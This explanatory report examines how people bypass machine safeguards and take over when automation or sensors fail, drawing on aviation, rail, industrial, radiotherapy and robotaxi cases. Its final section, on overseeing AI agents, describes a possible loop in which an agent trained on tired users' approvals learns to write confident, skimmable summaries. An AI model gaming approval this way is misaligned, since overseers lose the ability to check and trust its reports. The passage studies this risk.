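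*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a survey of 839 people, mostly workplace safety professionals. Asked which tasks most often led people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% named setting up and adjusting machines, and 51.1% named repair. All three often require someone to watch the machine move at close range. If the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do that, such as a slow-speed mode, the operator has a practical reason to disable the guard.

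The respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated, at least temporarily, on 27.2% of machines. Of the respondents, 50.7% knew of a case in which a superior was aware of it, and 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's own staff do it. These figures reflect the impressions of people who chose to answer a survey, and the share of machines is an especially rough estimate, but they suggest that bypassing is common and that superiors sometimes know about it.

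### Operator error or design error?

Lee and colleagues classified unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of the 369 robot accidents they studied in Korea (64%), and unsafe conditions as the direct cause of the other 132. This appears to support the view that operators mostly cause their own accidents. That view has some merit, since many victims entered a machine that still had power, sometimes against a written procedure. Better training or supervision might have kept them out.

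However, the largest category of unsafe behaviour, with 148 cases, was "access to dangerous places or parts", which is close to the first of Backström's three conditions. Anyone who clears a jam inside a live machine falls into this category, whether they were careless, under pressure or following instructions, because it records only where they were. The boundary between unsafe behaviour and unsafe conditions is also blurred, because Lee and colleagues put 29 accidents labelled "troubleshooting" under unsafe conditions.

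Lee and colleagues link access to dangerous places with heavy workloads, haste and tight delivery deadlines, and they criticise companies for leaving these pressures out of their risk assessments. A 1995 accident in Quebec shows why attributing accidents to workers' "behaviour" can be misleading. Every ten to fifteen cycles, a woman bypassed the guard on a plastics press by climbing onto its hydraulic unit to spray lubricant on the mould, which eventually crushed three of her fingers. Someone at work had suggested this method to her so that production would not have to stop.

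Dźwiarek (2004) argues for blaming design in *An Analysis of Accidents Caused by Improper Functioning of Machine Control Systems*. Dźwiarek identified 54 accidents, out of about 700 in Poland, that involved improper functioning of a machine's control system. Workers behaved incorrectly in every accident analysed, but usually in response to a sudden situation that the machine created. In 58% of the 54 accidents, the control system lacked a safety function that might have prevented the injury, such as detecting a person in the danger zone. Dźwiarek concludes that designers should treat a worker's mistake as "a normal event instead of a deviation causing an accident."

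Part of this result follows from Dźwiarek's definitions, which were bound to make design a major cause. Dźwiarek assumes that a machine built to the relevant standards should not cause accidents through its own properties, and counts even an operator's deliberate use of a wrong procedure as a design error. Dei Svaldi and Charpentier's finding that adequate protection could have prevented almost 90% of the French accidents or made them less severe has a related weakness, because investigators made that judgement after the accident, when it was obvious which guard had been missing.

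The Polish data show that both readings can be true of the same accident. It is more useful to ask which change would have prevented it, and the evidence favours better design and maintenance. People at the factories already knew about most of the faults in the Swedish cases, and a third of the French accidents happened on equipment with no protection against the hazard. Better training for newcomers would not have been enough, because in about 70% of the French cases the victim was doing a familiar task, and a similar share had been in the job for more than three months. Beyond factories, *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of 60 years of research, notes that critics have questioned how far the "human error approach" helps explain accidents.

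Design can't remove all the danger either, because some faults can only be found with the power on. Backström recommends eliminating machine failures where possible, planning for those that remain, and giving operators the means to cope with surprises. Safety devices should hamper the work as little as possible, and there should also be organisational and social barriers to unsafe work. The operator's conduct still matters then, but someone who makes a single mistake is less likely to lose a hand.

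### The general mechanism

Factory work is fairly safe when the machine runs and people stay out, or when people go in and the machine has no energy to move. Correcting a fault often falls between the two. The machine has stopped, so going in seems reasonable, but it still has power and will move as soon as it receives the right signal. Its safeguards may also be off because they got in the way of the work.

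Being close to the machine is therefore only part of the explanation. A bystander next to a jammed machine may be safe while the part stays stuck. The person who frees the part is just as close, but may also start the machine by freeing it.

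## What happens when the failed part is the sensor or the safety system?

A jammed part usually stops a production line, but a system can keep running after a sensor or safeguard fails. An airliner that has lost its speed readings keeps flying, and a metro without signals keeps carrying passengers unless someone stops it. People then have to troubleshoot the system while it is running, and a mistake can kill hundreds of passengers.

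Failures of sensors and safety systems follow at least four patterns. A sensor may stop giving usable readings, so the automation switches off and people have to take control. A sensor may give a false reading that the automation acts on, and people have to work out why the machine is misbehaving. A safety system may break down, and staff may replace it with a manual procedure. Or technicians may test or repair a safety system and unknowingly leave it faulty.

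Well-known accidents can show how each of these failures unfolds, but not how often it ends badly, because investigators seldom write long reports about failures that people handled safely.

### A lost sensor: Air France 447

Air France flight 447 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain was on a rest break, as is normal on a flight of that length, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed nearly two years after the crash.

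| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot switches off and one co-pilot takes manual control |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | All three displayed speeds agree |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
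| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning the wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The co-pilot kept pulling the nose up through most of the stall warning. The aircraft fell at about 10,000 feet per minute, and everyone on board died.

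The speed readings had come back long before that. The BEA also simulated the first 50 seconds or so without the pilot's inputs, and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in pitch or altitude. In those first seconds, the pilot only needed to keep the wings level with gentle corrections. The blocked probes caused the autopilot to disconnect, which left two surprised pilots flying an aircraft that was not in a dangerous position.

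The displays gave the pilots little help. The aircraft's computers had detected the sudden fall in the speed readings but displayed no message about it. The screen for system faults listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and of some flight protections. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger.

The second co-pilot read these messages aloud, and the BEA concluded that finding the fault had become more important to him than watching the flight path. He therefore didn't notice the climb at first. When he did, he told his colleague several times to descend, then went back to looking for the fault once the climb seemed to be under control. He was troubleshooting as a mechanic would on a stopped machine, while the aircraft was flying at several hundred kilometres an hour.

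Even the stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed was very low, the system treated its measurements as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measurements became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice, he appears to have reacted by pulling the nose up, which silenced the warning.

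AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's list of causes, which includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path." That wording might suggest that two unusually poor pilots crashed an aircraft with a minor fault. The BEA's study of 13 earlier losses of airspeed on A330 and A340 aircraft provides some evidence for this view and some against it.

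All 13 flights stayed within the aircraft's safe limits, so crews could survive losing valid airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every crew was later able to use it again. Altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents. One crew had invalid readings continuously for three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than the initial loss on flight 447.

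However, the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four crews had not recognised the problem. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and almost all the crews who heard it considered it surprising and irrelevant. The crew of flight 447 made several of the same mistakes. The main difference was that most of the other pilots kept the aircraft steady while they were confused.

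The BEA could explain the pilot's first sharp pull as a startled reaction, but could only suggest reasons why he kept the nose up, such as mental overload or an earlier wish to climb above the clouds. Other pilots had reacted similarly. On a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots moved their controls violently for several minutes after the probes iced over, though the altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The BEA had left this flight out of the 13 because it had no crew report, and several others because it lacked information. The safe outcomes of those 13 flights are therefore not a reliable measure of how often crews coped.

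Because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path in those incidents, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk to be under control. They did not find out that crews were not using the procedure. All three pilots on flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous 15 months, but in a scenario just after take-off, with no alarms and no surprise. Surprise is also difficult to reproduce in the experiments on how people take over from automation.

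### A false reading: the Boeing 737 MAX

On flight 447, the computers rejected the bad speed readings. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, software acted on a bad reading and pushed the nose down.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It was designed to lower the nose if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, became too large. A high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

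The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident investigations. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) summarises the preliminary accident reports and examines how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS operating when it should not.

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. The captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds.

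The crew countered this movement and the next one. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same error of about 20 degrees. They had a shaking control column and conflicting readings, and corrected several nose-down movements before they noticed the pattern. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he told an engineer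 about the conflicting speed and altitude readings and a warning light.

The same aircraft had much the same fault on two consecutive flights, and the first crew found the right switches while the second did not. This is as close to a controlled comparison as accident records are likely to provide. It shows that a crew could diagnose the fault, but not that most crews would. The first crew's safe landing also shows how easily a serious hazard can be mistaken for a set of faulty indications.

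On 7 November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised the flight manual. It added a description of the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction for pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. Its left sensor soon read 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right one.

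The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches after the second nose-down movement, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief nose-up commands to the electric motor, which suggests that the motor had been reconnected. This let MCAS operate again, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down. All 157 people on board died. A broadly correct diagnosis was not enough, because the crew still had to undo what the automation had already done.

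Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly. In a simulator, the company moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and assessed how pilots responded. But it did not simulate a false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not face a shaking control column or conflicting instruments. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, correct it at once and follow a procedure from memory if it continued. On that basis it classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

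The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. On all three flights, including the one that landed safely, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. FAA guidance permitted such assumptions but gave manufacturers no clear instructions for taking multiple alerts into account, so the NTSB recommended checks on other aircraft types as well as the MAX.

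The NTSB's findings do not clear the pilots. In a statement accompanying the recommendations, the NTSB explained that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which were a matter for the accident investigations still under way. It did find that Boeing had treated a prompt human response as part of the protection against a failure, but had tested that response without the confusion that the failure would cause.

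The NTSB compared the two MAX accidents with Air France 447 because in all three the crew received many alerts and no clear guidance on what to do first. But if left alone, the Airbus would have stayed near its altitude for a while, whereas the MAX would have kept lowering its nose.

### A manual procedure: Shanghai metro Line 10

Pilots may have only seconds to discover which system has failed. But railway staff often know that the signals are down and have a written procedure for running trains without them, so the danger is in how they carry it out.

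Signalling keeps trains apart by preventing one from entering a section of track that another still occupies. Without it, staff can do the same job by telephone, but they must confirm that the previous train has left a section before letting the next one in. The safety of this fallback depends on people knowing where each train is.

On 27 September 2011, Line 10 of the Shanghai metro lost its signals near Xintiandi station at 2:10 p.m., according to ABC News' *Shanghai Subway Crash Enrages Chinese 'Netizens'* (2011). Staff switched to manual control and trains slowed down. At 2:51 p.m., one train ran into the back of another that had stopped between stations. The Associated Press (2011) reported that staff were directing trains by telephone at the time.

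The metro operator quickly blamed its staff for the collision. According to SHINE's *Human error blamed for Metro crash*, the operator said that a power loss had affected the signals, and that staff had begun dispatching trains manually and had not strictly followed the rules.

The official investigation agreed in part. According to *Negligence cited in subway accident* (Wu, 2011), investigators found that the immediate cause was errors people made after the electronic signalling had failed, but they also blamed faulty installation of the backup power systems. The collision killed nobody but injured 295 people, about 70 of whom were still in hospital ten days later. The authorities punished 12 people.

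These findings fit the pattern well. The staff kept the line running without signals for about 40 minutes, so the signal failure did not directly cause the collision. They had cut the trains' speed, which probably made the impact less severe, but low speed does not keep trains apart. A dispatcher who is wrong about where a train has stopped can still send another towards it, and the system that would normally have prevented this was out of service.

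Staff may also switch off the safeguard and never begin the manual procedure. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) describes such a case on a subway on 15 March 2010. A train had just left a station when its automatic train control, which normally enforces speed limits and responds to the signals, braked and stopped it after about 17 metres. The control centre told the driver to switch the system off and carry on, but nobody introduced the substitute method for keeping trains apart.

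The train entered its final station on a route to a platform occupied by another train. The driver saw the other train, braked hard and stopped about 60 metres short. The control centre had removed a protection to get the train moving and had not replaced it with another, so the driver's eyesight was the only safeguard left for that part of the journey.

### A faulty return to service: Buncefield and Balasore

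On the night of 10 December 2005, workers at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, north of London, were filling a tank with petrol. A gauge was supposed to show the tank's level in the control room and set off alarms as it filled. A separate high-level switch was supposed to stop the flow and sound a final alarm if the gauge or the staff failed. Neither worked that night. The official account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the two British agencies that jointly regulated major industrial hazards.

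The switch had a test lever. A technician raised the lever to imitate a full tank, checked that the alarm circuit worked, and returned the lever to the horizontal. A padlock was supposed to hold it there, because the switch did not work if the lever dropped any lower. The lower position was only for tanks where the same type of switch detected a low fuel level, so it had no use on this tank.

The contractor apparently thought that the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests, the lever was either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. A technician could therefore show that the alarm worked and disable it in the same visit, and the test gave everyone a reason to trust the switch.

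The gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months after the tank came back from maintenance on 31 August 2005. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called the contractor. Nobody found the cause, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck because staff did not log every failure. Like the recurring jams in the Swedish factories, the fault was easy to tolerate because it was familiar and had a quick remedy.

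At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December, the gauge stuck again. The screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, and none of the gauge's alarms sounded because they depended on that reading. Supervisors usually relied on the alarms to know when a tank was nearly full. They could view the full details of only one tank at a time, and this tank's window was at or near the back of a stack on the single screen. Nothing prompted them to open it, though if they had, they might have noticed that the level had stopped rising.

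Petrol began to spill from the roof by 5:37 a.m. It formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which tanker drivers and passers-by noticed before the control room staff did. At 6:01, someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was almost empty early on a Sunday.

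The gauge and the switch looked like independent protections, but each had become an excuse for not repairing the other. The depot depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often disabled. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauge system was becoming unreliable, so at least some staff knew about that problem, but they did not know that the existing switch could not protect them.

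The Balasore collision in India had a similar origin but a much higher toll. On 2 June 2023, the Coromandel Express approached Bahanaga Bazar station in Odisha under a green signal for the main line, but the points, the movable rails that direct a train, led to a side line where a freight train was standing. India Infra Hub's *Human Error, Multiple Lapses Caused Balasore Train Tragedy* quotes the finding of this mismatch from the Commissioner of Railway Safety's inquiry. According to the magazine Frontline, the express struck the freight train at full speed, and its derailed coaches hit the end of another passenger train.

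The Balasore train accident killed 295 people, seriously injured 176 and left hundreds more with lesser injuries, according to a government statement in *Inquiry Report on Balasore Train Accident* (2023), from the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house. The statement attributes the wrong signal to mistakes in an earlier alteration of the signalling circuit and in later work to replace an electric barrier at a level crossing. Scroll's *Faulty signalling, botched repairs led to Odisha train accident* dates the circuit alteration to 2018 and the barrier work to a few hours before the collision.

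The level-crossing barrier had given frequent trouble, and staff modified the circuit to fix it, according to BusinessLIVE's *Faulty signal repairs caused deadly India rail crash* (2023). The news site ThePrint reports that they worked without an approved circuit diagram for that station, which the inquiry called a wrong step. Vajiram & Ravi's *Odisha Accident*, a summary for exam candidates, adds that wrongly labelled wires had gone unnoticed for years and led to a mix-up during the work. In repairing a safeguard for people on the road, the staff damaged the one that protected the trains.

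The driver of the express could not have detected the fault in time to stop, because a green signal looks the same from the cab whether or not the points are set correctly. Railway staff had better opportunities to find it. ThePrint reports that the station manager had not told the signalling department about "repeated unusual behaviour" of the switches between the two tracks. The inquiry also pointed to a May 2022 incident with faulty wiring elsewhere in the same railway division. According to Sambad English, the inquiry concluded that action after that incident would have prevented the collision.

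### A correct reading that staff did not believe: Zaragoza

An instrument may still give a correct reading after a faulty repair. This happened in December 1990 at a hospital in Zaragoza, Spain, where a linear accelerator treated cancer patients with electron beams, according to slides for medical physicists by the International Union for Physical and Engineering Sciences in Medicine (IUPESM, 2014).

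A radiotherapy accelerator's beam stopped when a transistor short-circuited. A technician who was working on another radiotherapy machine nearby came to repair it. To restore the beam, he adjusted all the accelerator's energy settings to the maximum, 36 million electronvolts (MeV). Staff then selected 7, 10 or 13 MeV for their patients, but the machine delivered 36 MeV each time. Its energy dial showed the high value, but the staff assumed that the dial was stuck and that the machine was delivering the energy they had selected.

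A magnet swept the narrow electron beam across the area that needed treatment, and its current had to match the electrons' energy. With the magnet set for 7 MeV, electrons at 36 MeV would swing only about a fifth as far as electrons at 7 MeV, because they are much harder to deflect. The radiation would then be concentrated on a smaller area, in addition to penetrating more deeply because of its higher energy.

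*Accidental overirradiation syndrome* (1993), a medical paper on the accident, reports that the faulty treatment lasted from 10 to 20 December. Symptoms took time to appear even after doses far above normal, so the patients' condition gave no immediate warning either. Some of the patients died. *Leçons tirées de l'accident d'un accélérateur linéaire de l'hôpital de Saragosse* (2009) describes the considerable changes Spain later made to its rules on protecting patients from radiation.

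The Zaragoza staff wrongly assumed that the dial was stuck, but they had some reason to. The machine had just come back from repair, it produced a beam, and stuck dials are fairly common. The dial's abnormal reading conflicted with the setting they had chosen, and they believed the setting, which let treatment continue. An independent measurement of the beam would have settled the question before the next patient. People at Buncefield made the opposite mistake, trusting a frozen gauge because its reading looked normal.

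### What separates the four patterns

These cases differ most clearly in what people know. Dispatchers who run trains by telephone know which safeguard they have lost. Pilots with no speed readings know that something is wrong but may not know what, and pilots with a false reading may also have instruments that contradict each other. After a faulty repair or test, people may believe that the safeguard is working, so nobody takes over its job, and their exposure window opens when they think it has closed.

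People also had different amounts of time in these accidents, and more time does not always make people safer. The crew of flight 447 had less than a minute before the continuous stall warning, while the Shanghai staff had about 40 minutes and the Zaragoza staff ten days. Extra time helped only if somebody used it to check where the trains were or what the beam was doing.

The right response also depends on what the system does if nobody intervenes. An aircraft in steady flight may need only small corrections while the crew look for the fault. If automation is acting on a false reading, the crew have to stop it first and may then have to reverse its effects. Trains without signals can stand still, which causes a delay, but a tank with a disabled switch keeps filling.

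These differences affect which protection is likely to work. Clearer displays could have helped the pilots of flight 447, but they would not have helped the driver at Balasore, whose signal was easy to read and showed the wrong indication. The best chance of preventing that accident was a return-to-service test of the signals and points together before the next train arrived.

Some accidents involve more than one kind of failure. At Buncefield, a gauge stuck and gave a false reading, and a switch that had not been properly returned to service offered no protection. In Shanghai, a faulty installation of backup power preceded the errors in the manual procedure. In either case, an investigator who stopped at the first failure would have missed another cause.

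## How well do people take over when automation fails?

People tend to take over well from failed automation when they have practised for that particular failure, and much less well otherwise. Experiments, pilots' reports and driving studies are better evidence of this than famous accidents such as Air France 447, though most cover only part of a takeover. Skill is not enough if one fault creates more work than the available people can handle.

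### Bainbridge's ironies

Researchers still cite the explanation of poor takeovers in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can, which leaves operators with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The automation also takes away much of the practice that operators need for those tasks.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong.

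Operators also forget how the plant behaves if they seldom use that knowledge, and new operators may never learn it properly in a classroom. They lack an up-to-date picture of the process too. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over from the automation immediately doesn't have that time.

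Watching the automation does not keep people ready to take over. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. At Buncefield, nobody noticed that the stuck gauge was keeping its alarms from sounding.

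Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She based this argument on earlier studies of skill and attention and did not measure takeovers. It implies a testable prediction that the more a system does for people, the worse they should perform when it stops.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

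In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a version of this prediction, which they call the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation (DOA). A system with a low degree of automation might only point out abnormal readings, while a more automated one would also choose what to do about them.

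Across the experiments, more automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked, and to worsen it when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Because the experiments measured performance differently, the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated how closely performance followed the degree of automation. On their scale, +1 means performance always rose with more automation and −1 means it always fell. The average was +0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a failure.

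The decline looked much steeper, at −0.90, when the more automated system chose actions and the less automated one only supplied information, but that figure seems to come from just two experiments.

These numbers measure how consistent the effect was, not how much worse people became. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those found a decline. Most participants were students new to the task. Novices have no existing skill to lose, so the experiments mainly tested whether people lose track of what a system is doing, not the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

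In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. More automation did not worsen the crews' performance after a failure, and it improved their awareness of the situation.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test what crews do when they lose automated help. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures that helped the crews kept working. Such help may well improve how a crew deals with a faulty valve. They also noted that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

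The point about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. But most of the evidence for the effect still comes from novices doing simple tasks, and Wickens and colleagues accept that its relevance to real workplaces is an open question.

### Practised and unpractised emergencies

Airline pilots train for failures, so their experience gives some idea of what practice can achieve. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) reviewed 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal situations. The paper called an emergency "textbook" if it generally involved a single fault, crews practised it often in a simulator, and a good checklist existed. Crews handled 19 of the 22 textbook emergencies well (86%), but only six of the other 85 situations (7%). One pilot wrote that their first engine shutdown in 20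 years of flying felt like something they had done a thousand times before.

The reports came from a US database to which aviation staff contribute voluntarily, so they do not show that crews mishandle 93% of unfamiliar emergencies. Burian and Barshi (2003) explain in *Emergency and abnormal situations* that nobody verifies these accounts and that they cannot show how often incidents occur. Crews that solved a problem smoothly may also have had less reason to report it.

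How the researchers sorted the reports probably exaggerates the contrast too. They classed an emergency as "textbook" partly because it had a good checklist, and a problem with the checklist could put a case among those that were not handled well. Some of the 79 unfamiliar emergencies in that group may therefore reflect a poor checklist rather than a poor response by the crew.

Individual reports do describe the difficulties Bainbridge expected. Two pilots who had to fly by hand after losing their electronic displays found that it took up their attention because they seldom did it. Another pilot went through the same procedure for lowering the landing gear six times in a row.

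Simulator sessions had not prepared crews for much of this. According to Burian and colleagues, instructors typically presented one malfunction after another, often resetting the simulator before the crew had fully dealt with the situation. The checklist normally worked, and crews rarely if ever met a fault without one, so they practised applying known solutions more than diagnosing faults.

### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

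Research on automated driving offers many more measurements, mostly of how quickly drivers resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed average times from 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, when a sound or vibration alerted them, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. They were slower when using a handheld device or doing another task that occupied their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

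But drivers who take over quickly may do it badly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, drivers who had more time available generally took longer to resume control and then performed better. With ten seconds instead of two, for example, a driver can look at the traffic before taking the wheel.

Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) notes that some drivers may have taken much longer than the average, and that collisions are outliers. Conditions with a longer average time also had more variation between drivers. A system that allows only the average takeover time would therefore give many drivers too little time.

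### Do professionals lose skill after using AI?

A study of colonoscopy in Poland comes closer than these driving and laboratory results to showing how months of working with AI affect an expert's ability. Budzyń and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four centres had introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 1,443 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

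The study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who worked without the AI throughout, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could have caused some of the fall. Even if the AI caused the fall, doctors may have looked less carefully without losing any ability. They also knew that the software was off, so the study measured unaided work rather than the response to a sudden failure. The result is a reason to keep checking unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

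### Practice and better displays

If lack of practice is the main problem, more practice should help. Burian and colleagues' textbook emergencies fit this, as does the finding that drivers respond faster after an earlier takeover. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them simulator practice if manual control was impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving strategies, not responses to particular failures.

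Displays can help people follow what the automation is doing. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller may hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. An operator who sees only a steady temperature would miss the fault, but one who also sees the cooling valve opening wider could step in earlier.

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested displays that made automation more visible. The displays helped when the automation controlled individual components, but the researchers could not reproduce the benefit in a third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. AI agents also work through tasks step by step, so simply showing people more of what an agent does may not prepare them to take over from it.

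### When one fault creates too much work

Practice and displays improve what each person can do, but there must also be enough people to respond. Waymo runs driverless taxis that can request advice from remote assistants in ambiguous situations. The assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, which can work well as long as few cars need help at once.

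On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they sent requests for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

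Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some signals had failed by noon without causing the cars notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo added that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

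The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars. It reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. In its first account, Waymo did not mention these incidents and said it had suspended service to keep clear of emergency vehicles.

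Calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services also backed up. City staff called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the remote assistants lacked skill. Suppose ten assistants can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 20, and eight requests normally arrive each minute. If a power cut raises this to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Training the assistants to work 20% faster would raise their capacity to 24 requests a minute, but the queue would still grow by six a minute.

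A small team can serve a large fleet because cars usually run into trouble at different times, but a power cut causes the same problem for many cars at once. Stanford CIS noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if they deal with each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask for help less often. This shortens the queue without adding staff, but cars will cross more dark junctions without a human check.

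Outsiders cannot easily judge whether autonomous vehicle companies have enough staff to assist their vehicles remotely. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Overseeing AI agents

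A person who reviews an AI agent's work can face both too many requests and too little practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to finish a task while also checking the agent's work, which it produces faster than anyone can read. After approving many requests, they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. Over time, people who no longer do the underlying work may lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

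Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train the agent using users' approval as a sign of success, approvals from tired users could teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then examine the agent's work even less.

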